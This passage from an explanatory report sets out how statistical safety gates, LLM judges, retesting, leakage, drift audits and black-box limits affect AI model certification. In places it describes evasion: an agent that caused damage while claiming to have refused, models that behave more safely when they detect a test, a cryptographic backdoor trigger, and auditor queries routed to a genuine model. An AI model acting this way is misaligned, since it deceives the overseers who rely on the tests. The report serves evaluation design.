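| PPI++ (weight 0.61) | 3.9% | upper bound 4.92% | yes |

The estimates are almost the same, but their standard errors differ. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. PPI++ with the best weight does as well as any method can for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions. Feng and colleagues also found that the PPI methods often had more power than their own procedure, especially with poor judges, though less than a test with known error rates. They defend their procedure because it shows the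 user how good the judge is, but a tester can show this by reporting the TPR and FPR and still use PPI++ for the verdict.

Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased when failures are more or less common in the calibration set than in the test set. For example, if a model fails 3% of the time but the tester adds failures to the calibration set until they make up 10% of it, PPI with the judge from the worked example estimates a failure rate of 3.8% on average. A calibration set with too few failures makes the model look safer than it is. The Rogan-Gladen estimator and Feng and colleagues' cut-off don't have this problem, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both sets.

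Small calibration sets are also a risk here. When *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used PPI to rank models with 5% of the items labelled, coverage was roughly 89% on two of three benchmarks.

For M, even PPI++ with the same judge and unlimited judged outputs would reduce the number of human labels needed by only a sixth to a quarter. If the judge's FPR were 0.2% instead of 2%, the reduction would be more than 60%. Ordinary PPI would be worse than ignoring the judge. When M's failure rate is 0.5%, its variance would be about four times that of human labels alone. These figures are rough because they rely on a normal approximation.

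M's tester could instead use the judge to decide which answers people should read. Suppose the judge flags 244 of 10,000 answers, and people confirm that 45 of those are harmful. The 97.5% upper bound on the rate of flagged failures is 0.60%. People then read 950 randomly chosen answers that the judge did not flag. If none is harmful, the 97.5% upper bound on the rate of missed failures is 0.39%. The two bounds add up to less than 1%, so M passes with a total risk of at most 5%, after people have labelled about 1,200 answers.

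This design needs no assumption about the judge's accuracy, because people check both kinds of mistake on M's own answers. But if M's failure rate is 0.5% and the judge misses a tenth of the failures, the 950 answers would include at least one missed failure nearly 40% of the time. A plan that allowed for one missed failure would need several hundred more labels and would save little work compared with having people grade a test of 1,941 answers.

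### A judge can treat two models differently

Finding 50 failures by a model that fails 3% of the time means labelling about 1,700 of its outputs. Evaluators can reduce this work by taking the failures from a less safe model or reusing a calibration set from last year's test, but they are then assuming that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption by having two larger models judge answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. He summarises a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is TPR − FPR and runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the judges had a J of 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's.

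Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate at biology, but the raw labels put it about 12 points behind. Correcting them with one shared calibration set put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate calibration sets correctly showed Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to between 13 and 15 points.

In mathematics, the two models were nearly equal, and the judges' J did not differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. Fiedler therefore concludes that similar J values do not justify sharing a calibration set, because comparing J can fail to reveal a problem.

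A pass/fail gate has the same weakness. Suppose the tester in the worked example calibrated the judge on another model, and the new model's harmful answers are subtler, so the judge catches 60% of them instead of 90%. The cut-off is still 5.24%, so a model that fails exactly 5% of the time is now flagged on 4.9% of its answers and passes about 94% of the time. A judge that reads only an agent's messages could miss even more, since one agent in Khurdi's tests caused damage while claiming to have refused.

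A gate should require a calibration set of labelled outputs from the model under test, produced with its current version and settings. Feng and colleagues add that the tester must choose the judge using a separate set of labelled outputs. Trying several judges on the calibration set and keeping the one with the most favourable result raises the risk of a false pass.

Fiedler recommends that every judge-based result state whether the score is raw or corrected, how many outputs people labelled, whether several models shared those labelled outputs, and the judge's error rates with intervals. If the judge is poor, he says, evaluators should weaken their claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

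### When people disagree about the right label

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that some protocol settles their disagreements. Feng and colleagues name noisy human labels on subjective tasks such as safety as an open problem.

At a 1% limit, even careful human graders may not be accurate enough. Suppose they recognise 95% of M's harmful answers and wrongly mark 0.5% of its acceptable ones as harmful. If M's true failure rate is 0.5%, they will report about 0.97%. Under the plan with 1,941 trials, this lowers M's chance of passing from 82% to about 6%. Rechecking every answer marked harmful would remove most of these false alarms, but the tester also has to recheck some of the answers marked acceptable. Otherwise, rechecking could only lower the failure count, which favours the developer.

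Some disagreements between graders aren't mistakes. For example, two experts can reasonably differ on whether an answer is harmful help if it describes a dangerous process in general terms but leaves out the quantities. The rule for combining their labels is therefore part of the definition of failure. Suppose three people grade 1,000 of M's answers. All three call 3 answers harmful, exactly two call another 4 harmful, and only one calls a further 9 harmful.

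| What counts as a failure | Failures | Verdict for M |
|---|---|---|
| All three graders call it harmful | 3 | pass |
| At least two do | 7 | inconclusive |
| At least one does | 16 | fail |

A confidence interval can't show which of these rows to use. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) includes a measure of how much the spread of human ratings differs from the spread of the judge's. It can help a tester choose a judge whose ratings vary on the same answers that people disagree about, but the gate still needs one label per answer.

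M's authority should therefore choose the row, the written criteria for harmful help, and the number of graders before the test. The graders should work independently, and the authority should publish how often they disagreed. A majority rule is reasonable for most harms. For the gravest, the authority could count an answer as a failure if any qualified grader calls it harmful, and set the limit to suit that stricter definition.

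## What happens with many tests and repeated attempts?

M's gate has so far been a single test taken once. A real authority may want separate tests for different kinds of dangerous help, and a developer whose model does not pass will usually want to try again. Extra tests and attempts can raise the risk of a false pass, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the authority combines the results.

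### When the model must pass every test

Suppose the authority divides its population into ten types of dangerous request and requires M to pass a separate test for each, with a limit of 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly passing each test. Berger (1980) proved in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* that the overall risk of wrongly passing M is still at most 5%.

Suppose M should not pass because it helps too often with hacking. To pass the whole gate, it must pass the hacking test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The other nine tests can only lower that chance. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. It works even if the tests are related or measure different things. Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. He considered it very difficult to model how the nine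 measurements relate to each other, but his method doesn't require such a model.

The risk comes closest to 5% when M is exactly at the limit for one type of request and almost perfect on the rest. If M were at the limit for all ten types and the tests were independent, it would pass them all about once in 10 trillion times. An authority that divided its 5% among the ten tests would therefore make the gate stricter than it needs to be.

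However, false fails accumulate across tests. If a good model passes each of ten independent tests 90% of the time, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. With 1,941 trials per test, a version of M that failed on 0.5% of requests of each type would pass the whole gate about 14% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,800 trials per test, or 38,000 in all. The authority should therefore give a type of harm its own test only if that harm alone would justify withholding a pass.

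### When one pass is enough

Berger's argument no longer applies if M needs to pass only one of several tests, or if its developer reports only the best result. If a model at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has about a 23% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵).

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of error by the number of tests. If the accepted risk is 5%, each of the five tests gets 1%. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5%.

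An authority also needs a correction if it publishes a separate finding for each type of request and wants at most a 5% risk that any favourable finding is wrong. Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same protection as Bonferroni but passes more good models:

1. For each type, the tester calculates how likely a model at the limit would be to produce so few failures.
2. The tester ranks the types from the lowest probability to the highest.
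3. With four types, the tester compares the lowest probability with 5% ÷ 4, the next with 5% ÷ 3, then 5% ÷ 2, then 5%.
4. The tester stops at the first probability above its threshold. That type and all later ones do not pass.

The table applies both methods to four tests of 1,000 trials each.

| Type of request | Failures | Chance of so few at a 1% failure rate | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
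|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 2 | 0.27% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Hacking | 3 | 1.01% | 1.25% | 1.67% |
| Fraud | 3 | 1.01% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Stalking | 4 | 2.87% | 1.25% | 5% |

M passes all four types under Holm but only three under Bonferroni. Holm can safely raise its threshold after each pass because either that pass was wrong, and the tester has already made a mistake, or it was correct, and fewer types remain on which the tester could make a first mistake.

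Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testers who evaluate several dangerous capabilities at once. A correction makes sense if someone will rely separately on each finding that a capability is absent. By Berger's argument, a single claim that all the capabilities are absent does not need one.

### Averages can hide a failed test

An authority could average the results to avoid these complications, but the average would have the same problem as China's pooled rate. Suppose M takes ten tests of 1,000 trials and fails twice on each of nine types of request but 60 times on the tenth. M passes, because its 78 failures in 10,000 trials are below the exact cut-off of 83 for a test of that size. Yet it gives harmful help on about 6% of requests of the tenth type, six times the limit. To control both the average and each type, the authority can require M to pass a pooled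 test as well as the ten separate ones. The total risk still stays at 5%, by Berger's argument.

### Repeated attempts

Retesting is a normal part of development. NPR describes developers testing a model, fixing it and testing it again before deciding whether to release it. Suppose the fixes do nothing and a model at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each independent attempt. It then has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and a 64% chance in twenty.

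The table compares four rules for a developer who may try up to five times, with 1,000 new requests on each attempt.

| Rule | Failures allowed | Chance that a model at 1% ever passes | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4 each time | 14% | 94% |
| Fixed number of attempts | 3 each time | 4.9% | 78% |
| Shared error budget | 4, then 3, 3, 1 and 1 | 4.9% | 72% |
| Pooled data | 3, 9, 17, 25 and 33 in total | under 4% | at least 95% |

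With a fixed number of attempts, the authority splits the 5% risk equally among them. With a shared error budget, each attempt uses up part of the 5%. A first attempt with a cut-off of 4 uses 2.9 percentage points, so later attempts have to be stricter. The shared budget suits developers who expect to pass the first time, because their chance of passing that attempt is 44%, compared with 26% under the equal split.

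Pooling is much better for a good model because every earlier trial still counts. After each attempt, the tester adds up all the results and compares the total with a cut-off that has a risk of about 1% or less. But pooling only works if the developer has not changed M between attempts, since otherwise the earlier results describe a different model. For a changed model, the authority can use a fixed number of attempts or an error budget. It should count attempts across all versions, or a developer could get another 5% chance by making a trivial change.

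### Always-valid methods

These rules all require the tester to plan when to look at the results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary test after every trial and stops at the first pass will eventually pass any model. Always-valid methods let the tester look at any time and add trials for any reason.

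Most of them use an e-process, which works like a betting account. The tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that M's failure rate is at or above the 1% limit, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. The balance at any moment is called an e-value. If the claim is true, the balance does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The authority can therefore pass M when the balance reaches $20. Wald's sequential test relies on the same guarantee.

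For M, the tester could bet that the true rate is 0.5%:

1. After each acceptable answer, the tester multiplies the balance by 0.995 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.005.
2. After each failure, the tester multiplies it by 0.005 ÷ 0.01, which halves it.
3. If an attempt ends without a pass, the tester carries the balance over to the next one.

Suppose M fails 6 times in its first 1,000 trials, and the balance ends at $2.34 without ever reaching $20. A month later, the developer pays for another 1,000 trials of the same model. M fails 5 times, and the balance ends at $10.97, again without ever reaching $20. On the third attempt, M gives 120 acceptable answers in a row, which brings the balance to $20, so M passes. Nobody had to set the number of attempts in advance. But the developer cannot reopen the account at $1 after a bad run, because the guarantee covers only one continuous account.

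This freedom makes passing harder. M, with its 11 failures, would have passed a single test planned for 2,000 trials. A model with no failures needs 595 trials to pass instead of 299. The chance of passing also depends on the choice of bet. With the one used here, a model with a failure rate of 0.5% passes after about 1,940 trials on average, but one at 0.8%, which also meets the requirement, has only about a 40% chance of ever passing. Zhou and colleagues describe versions that adjust the bet as results come in.

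The tester can also turn the account into a confidence sequence, a series of upper bounds that are all valid at once. The tester keeps a separate account for every possible limit and bets on half that limit in each. The upper bound is the lowest limit whose account has reached $20. After 5 failures in 1,000 trials, this bound is 1.29%, compared with 1.05% for the ordinary exact bound. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models one sample at a time and stops when the interval is narrow enough. M's tester would instead stop once the upper bound fell below 1%.

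M's tester still has to draw requests at random. Zhou and colleagues propose a test for auditors who instead choose each request based on earlier answers. The test checks whether the model performs well enough on every subgroup above a certain size, for instance every kind of request that makes up at least 2% of the population. The auditor bets against whichever subgroups look weak. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, as few as 20 observations were sometimes enough to reach a conclusion.

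An auditor who finds a weak subgroup has shown that the model is not robust, but finding none shows only that this auditor's strategy did not uncover one. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass covers all large subgroups only if the auditor would be certain to find a weak one eventually, and even then only as the auditor's budget grows without limit.

### Tuning to the test

Developers can also keep trying in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, allowed some developers to test several private versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

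To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points or more, so a gap of 17 between identical copies is unsurprising. Reporting only the higher score is therefore misleading. Two pairs are too few to estimate how much developers usually gain this way. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

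The same practice would badly weaken M's gate. If a developer ran the 1,000-trial test on 27 versions that were all exactly at the limit, there would be a 54% chance that at least one passed. The developer can still make 27 versions and choose the best, but then has to test the chosen version on requests that weren't used to choose it. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard ban developers from withdrawing scores and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

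Training on material similar to a test can also raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. The equivalent for a safety gate would be a model that refuses the kinds of harmful request it has seen in the test but still helps with others.

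OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that evaluators with black-box access risk disclosing their test to the developer when they send it prompts, perhaps through its API. As a precaution, Scale AI keeps its prompts private and limits entries from developers who may already have logged them, according to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024).

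Suppose M's true failure rate is 1.5%, but 80% of the test's requests have leaked and the developer has trained M to refuse them. M then fails on only 0.3% of the test and passes a 1,000-trial test 82% of the time. A confidence interval cannot correct for this. The tester can look for leakage by comparing M's failure rates on old and new requests, and can prevent most of it by drawing new requests for every attempt. M's authority can easily draw new requests because it has defined a large population of them. If each request takes an expert hours to write, the authority will want to reuse them and will then have to keep them secret.

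### Sequestered test sets

A sequestered test set is hidden from the developers whose models are tested on it. NIST announced the launch of a programme of such tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Under NIST's road map (2026), data providers submit original datasets that others cannot access, and developers can volunteer their models for testing on them. NIST plans to expand from three tests to hundreds of tasks and datasets.

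NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, none of them for safety. One on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices) has 641 trials, one on human genetic variants has 10,000, and one on recognising emergencies in images has 3,000. The smallest would have enough trials for a safety gate with a 1% limit. The other two could support a limit of 0.1%, though a test with 3,000 trials could allow no failures.

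NIST posts the results of every system developers submit and names the organisations behind them, so a developer cannot publish only its best score. NIST's leaderboard will include measures of uncertainty. The *FAQs* caution that results may not carry over to new data and tasks, and that NIST's reports do not endorse any product.

Sequestered data can still leak slowly. A developer who submits many slightly different versions of a model learns which changes raise the score on the hidden questions, so the host also has to limit attempts or replace questions.

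The US government is also collecting private tests of dangerous knowledge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a centre at NIST. A Scale executive said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company holds the data back. Scale has run the questions on about 30 models. If it did so through the developers' own interfaces, the secrecy of the questions depends on those developers' logging policies.

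*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution. Google DeepMind and several partners ran confidential prompts on a Gemini Flash-Lite model inside a secure computing environment. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined, whose software managed the process, says that Google could not see the answers either. The pilot ran on Google's cloud, so evaluators have to trust the cryptographic checks that show what the environment is running.

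Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. If M's authority hides its requests, nobody else can see that 200 of them are near-copies of each other, that some are harmless, or that graders marked correct refusals as failures. The authority can reduce this problem by publishing the definition of the population, the grading rules and a few sample requests, and by giving an independent reviewer access to everything else. It can also release each test set after retiring it, unless the requests are dangerous.

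The rules for reaching a verdict should be public, because knowing the cut-off does not help a developer cheat. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House has withheld key documents about its voluntary framework from a nonprofit that sued for them. Without such documents, outsiders cannot tell whether a tester followed the rules or changed them after seeing the results.

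### What to fix before the test

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that a NIST draft advises evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. A gate needs more detail, because any choice left open after the test can act as an extra attempt. Suppose M takes the 1,000-trial test with a cut-off of 4. If its developer may remove one failure as an "invalid request", the risk of a false pass rises from 2.9% to 6.6%. Removing two raises it to 13%.

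Researchers call a plan that they record before collecting data a pre-registration. M's could look like this:

| Item | What the authority writes down |
|---|---|
| Test set | Up to five sets of 1,000 requests, which the tester draws at random from the defined population after the developer has submitted M |
| Settings | The exact version of M, with the filters and temperature that users get, and one answer per request |
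| Grader | Three people who work independently from written criteria, with the majority deciding |
| Exclusions | None for content. If a technical fault prevents an answer, the tester resends the request once and counts a second fault as a failure |
| Cut-off | M passes with at most 3, 9, 17, 25 or 33 failures in total after each successive set |
| Stopping rule | The tester checks the total only after a complete set, and stops at the first pass or after the fifth set |

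The authority can publish everything except the requests. Before sending the first request of each set, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the list of requests. If anyone later changes a request, the code will no longer match the list, so a reviewer with access to the list can confirm that the tester used the original.

Testers still can't foresee some problems, such as a fault in the grading software that affects half the answers. The tester should record the problem and have someone who has not seen the results decide what to do. If the only fair solution is to start again with new requests, the authority should count that as another attempt unless nobody had seen any results.

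## Does a pass hold for the model that people use?

M's upper bound accounts only for chance in the requests and answers that the tester happened to get. It assumes that the tester drew the requests from the right population, that nobody has changed M since, and that M behaves in use as it did in the test. If one of these assumptions is wrong, M can pass a well-run test and still give harmful help far more often than the limit allows. As with an inaccurate judge, running more trials would not fix the problem.

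### When real requests differ from test requests

Suppose most requests in the authority's population are plainly worded, but many real users disguise what they want. Suppose also that M's failure rate for each type of request is the same in the test and in use.

| Type of request | M's failure rate | Share of test population | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 0.1% | 85% | 35% |
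| Framed as fiction | 1.1% | 12% | 40% |
| Split into harmless-looking steps | 6.1% | 3% | 25% |
| M's overall failure rate | | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The tester calculates each overall rate by multiplying each type's failure rate by its share and adding the results. For the test population, the rate is 0.85 × 0.1% + 0.12 × 1.1% + 0.03 × 6.1%, or 0.4%. With 1,941 trials and a cut-off of 12, M would pass about 95% of the time, even though its failure rate in use is twice the limit.

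A tester who knows the real share of each request type can reweight the results in the same way, but the test may contain too few of the requests that matter. A sample of 1,000 has only about 30 requests split into steps. Even if M failed on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for that type would be 9.5%. These requests make up a quarter of real use, so they alone could bring the overall rate to 2.4%. The tester therefore has to plan the test to include enough requests of each type.

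The authority could instead require M to pass a separate test, with a 1% limit, for each type. M's failure rate would then be below 1% for any mix of those types, so the authority would not need to know the real shares, though it would still need a complete list of types.

Hostile users make any fixed mix unreliable. They give up on wordings that M refuses and share the ones that work, so after release the mix shifts towards M's weaknesses. A sample of last year's traffic can describe ordinary use, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker will get from M.

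### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing an attack success rate with M's limit or with another model's rate. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). To define the quantity, the tester has to specify what attackers want, what they can do, and what counts as success.

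They show that a published comparison broke the first condition. An earlier study reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for another method, GCG. For each request, Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers and a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG got one answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

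Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models under 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. They also sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study reached 88%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Still, much of the apparent power of sophisticated attacks may come from trying many times.

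M's limit applies to one answer per request. If M's failure rate is 0.4% and every request has the same chance of failure, someone who sends a request 100 times has a 33% chance of getting harmful help at least once. If M instead always fails on 0.4% of requests and never on the rest, repeating a request doesn't change the result. M is equally likely to pass the gate in either case. An authority worried about persistent users should define a trial as, say, up to 100 attempts at one request, count it as a failure if any attempt succeeds, and set a separate limit for the failure rate per trial.

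The second condition fails when the test requests are not really harmful. In the study with 17 attack methods, the "adult content" category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven borderline and two acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety. Judges that make different mistakes on different models also distort comparisons.

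### Detecting changes after the test

Developers keep updating their models, and a regulator with black-box access cannot see the updates. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, propose a method that compares a certified model with the current service:

1. In the baseline phase, the auditor sends prompts to the certified model and scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
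2. Later, the auditor sends the same prompts to the current service in batches and scores its answers in the same way.
3. A small neural network, which the auditor has trained only on earlier batches, bets that the old and new scores differ in a particular way.
4. The account starts at $1 and grows when the bets succeed. If it reaches $20, the auditor concludes that the behaviour has changed.

This is an always-valid test, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

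Some changes are too small to matter, so the auditor can set a tolerance. The method then divides the balance by a fixed amount for each prompt, and only a difference larger than the tolerance can make the balance grow reliably. A tolerance of 0.0038, for example, reduces the balance by about 0.4% per prompt. Richter and colleagues chose that value because it was the estimated difference between a Llama 3 model and the same model with different sampling settings. The tolerance measures how far apart two sets of scores are, so an authority cannot derive it directly from a 1% limit on failures.

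The method was tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing each model's safety training in stages produced 10 altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. The false alarm rate, measured by comparing each model with itself, stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

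Another experiment shows why an auditor should not rely on a developer's assurance that an update is harmless. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 further to make five versions, each on a different group of mostly ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and its answers became more toxic on average. At low tolerances, the test detected all five changes every time. The most toxic version, trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than one deliberately trained to refuse less.

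The test's main drawback for M's gate is that it starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, so the absence of an alarm does not show that M still meets its limit. An alarm does not prove that M got worse either, since the test also flagged a model that was better at translation. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss isolated changes such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it receives a particular input.

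M's authority could monitor the failure rate more directly by betting that it has risen to 2%. The tester would draw new requests, double the balance after each failure and multiply it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99 after each acceptable answer. At a 2% failure rate, the balance would reach $20 after about 830 requests on average. The tester should start a new account every month, because a low balance delays detection. After 1,000 requests at a failure rate of 0.4%, the balance would typically be less than a tenth of a cent, and the tester would need about 1,900 extra requests to detect a later rise to 2%. Each new account brings another risk of a false alarm, but a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary retest.

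### Checking which model answers

A service offered under the tested model's name can send some requests to a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe providers' reasons for this, such as saving money or coping with heavy demand. The substitute may be a smaller model or a quantised version, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. If the tested model fails on 0.4% of the requests it answers, but a tenth of all requests go to a substitute that fails on 10%, the service's overall failure rate is 1.36%.

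Testers often can't tell from text alone that a model has been changed. When Cai and colleagues asked models what they were, the models usually named their family, but gave correct technical details such as their size less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make them claim another identity. Classifiers that identify models by writing style did no better than guessing at telling original versions from quantised ones. A statistical comparison of two sets of answers detected quantisation in the smaller models less than 20% of the time, even when the quantised version wrote every answer in one set.

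A newer method is better at detecting when a different model has been substituted. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Legitimate settings, such as a higher temperature, shift the whole batch of answers together, while a substitute model writes individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature. Across 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

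M's tester cannot use this method without help, because it requires the probabilities that the claimed model assigns to each answer. The services in the *API-TAIL* experiments offered models with public weights, so anyone could calculate these probabilities, but M's weights are private. The tester could keep M's answers from the original test and compare them with new ones, but this kind of comparison often missed quantisation.

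A dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's queries if they follow an unusual pattern, and send only those queries to the genuine model (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). M's tester should therefore send requests through ordinary accounts and spread them over time. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that can prove which software they are running. These require the provider's cooperation, so an authority would have to make them a condition of approval.

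### When to test again

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends repeating adversarial tests, especially after structural changes to the system. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and Canada requires federal institutions to update their assessments of automated decision systems both on a schedule and after changes.

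M's authority could write its own triggers into the gate:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer trains M further, replaces it or lowers its numerical precision | Full test with new requests |
| The developer changes the filters, hidden instructions, default temperature or tools | Full test with new requests |
| Monthly monitoring produces an alarm | Full test, with restrictions on M if the evidence is strong |
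| The mix of real requests shifts | Reweight the results, and test any type that had too few trials |
| A new way of wording harmful requests spreads | Add it to the population and test it separately |
| A year passes without any of these | Full test with new requests |

Grading 1,941 answers takes about 65 hours, so a developer that changes M every week and retests it each time would need more than one full-time grader. The authority could allow small updates with monitoring alone and require a full test every three months. Between tests, however, M's pass would apply to an earlier version of the model.

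### Conditions that are rare in the test but common in use

Srivastava (2026) argues in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a black-box tester cannot reliably estimate the risk from a model whose harmful behaviour depends on a condition that hardly ever occurs in the test.

His first result applies to a tester who draws requests at random, as M's tester does. Suppose one version of M is completely safe, and a second is identical except that it always gives harmful help when some condition holds, such as a particular topic earlier in the conversation. That condition holds for one in 10,000 test requests but one in 50 requests in actual use.

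1. A tester who draws 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of never meeting the condition.
2. In that case, both versions of M give the same answers, so the tester must report the same estimate for both.
3. Their true failure rates in use are 0% and 2%, so the two errors must average at least 1 percentage point.
4. Because this happens in about 90% of tests, the average error over both versions is at least 0.9 points.

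Srivastava's general formula is more cautious and gives half that figure:

average error ≥ (share in use × difference in harm ÷ 4) × (1 − share in test)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of requests, and the difference in harm is 1 because the second version always fails under the condition and the first never does. The reasoning is correct, and with a 1% limit the unsafe version would almost certainly pass M's gate. A tester would need about 30,000 requests from the test population for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

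The result assumes that the tester has no access to real use. If M's tester could draw 1,000 requests from real traffic, about 20 would meet the condition, and M would almost certainly not pass. Srivastava's examples have the same remedy. In one, developers test a self-driving car with very little snow, and someone then uses it in a snowy region. Testing the car in more snow would reveal the problem without anyone inspecting its software.

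His second result covers testers who choose each request based on earlier answers, but it is much weaker. The minimum error now depends on how rare the condition is in the test, and in this example it is only about 0.002 percentage points, which is negligible beside a 1% limit. As Srivastava acknowledges, the proof places the dangerous inputs at random among all possible inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in the test.

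He uses cryptography to get a large gap against such testers. In his construction, the system through which people use the model attaches a code to every request. Only someone with a secret key can produce the code, and the model misbehaves when a request includes a valid one. A tester without the key could send requests for years and get only safe answers. The argument relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the tester being unable to obtain valid codes. If a tester used M through the ordinary app, the system might attach valid codes to their requests automatically.

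Srivastava also argues that inspecting a model's internals avoids these limits, but his comparison is unfair because he gives samples from real use to the inspector and not to the black-box tester. To estimate a failure rate within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, his formula requires the inspector to have about 990,000 samples, even with a perfect tool for detecting the hidden condition. A black-box tester with samples from real use could grade the answers directly and would need about 18,000, by Hoeffding's inequality. Srivastava's correction for an imperfect tool is also wrong except in special cases.

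He notes that his results concern worst-case models and do not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour. But a model can behave differently without a secret code. Srivastava, citing earlier research, says that models can detect whether they are being tested and behave more safely when they are. M's authority should therefore obtain samples of real use, or monitor M after release, instead of enlarging a test that misses the relevant conditions.

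### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. M's gate relies on such assumptions, but only to support a claim about an average rate. Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access is mostly about other questions, such as the worst that a model can do.

An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, while an outsider has to search by trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor can also train the model further to uncover abilities behind its refusals. Other researchers have fine-tuned a model on a small number of harmful examples and almost entirely removed its safety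 training.

Inspecting a model's internal activity might give stronger evidence that it lacks a harmful behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An outsider can only look for signs of this in many test conversations. If an auditor found that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be better evidence that it does not adapt its answers. Casper and colleagues admit that the methods for inspecting internal activity are imperfect. Access to training data and company documents helps with different problems, such as finding illegal material in the data or checking how the developer responded to earlier warnings.

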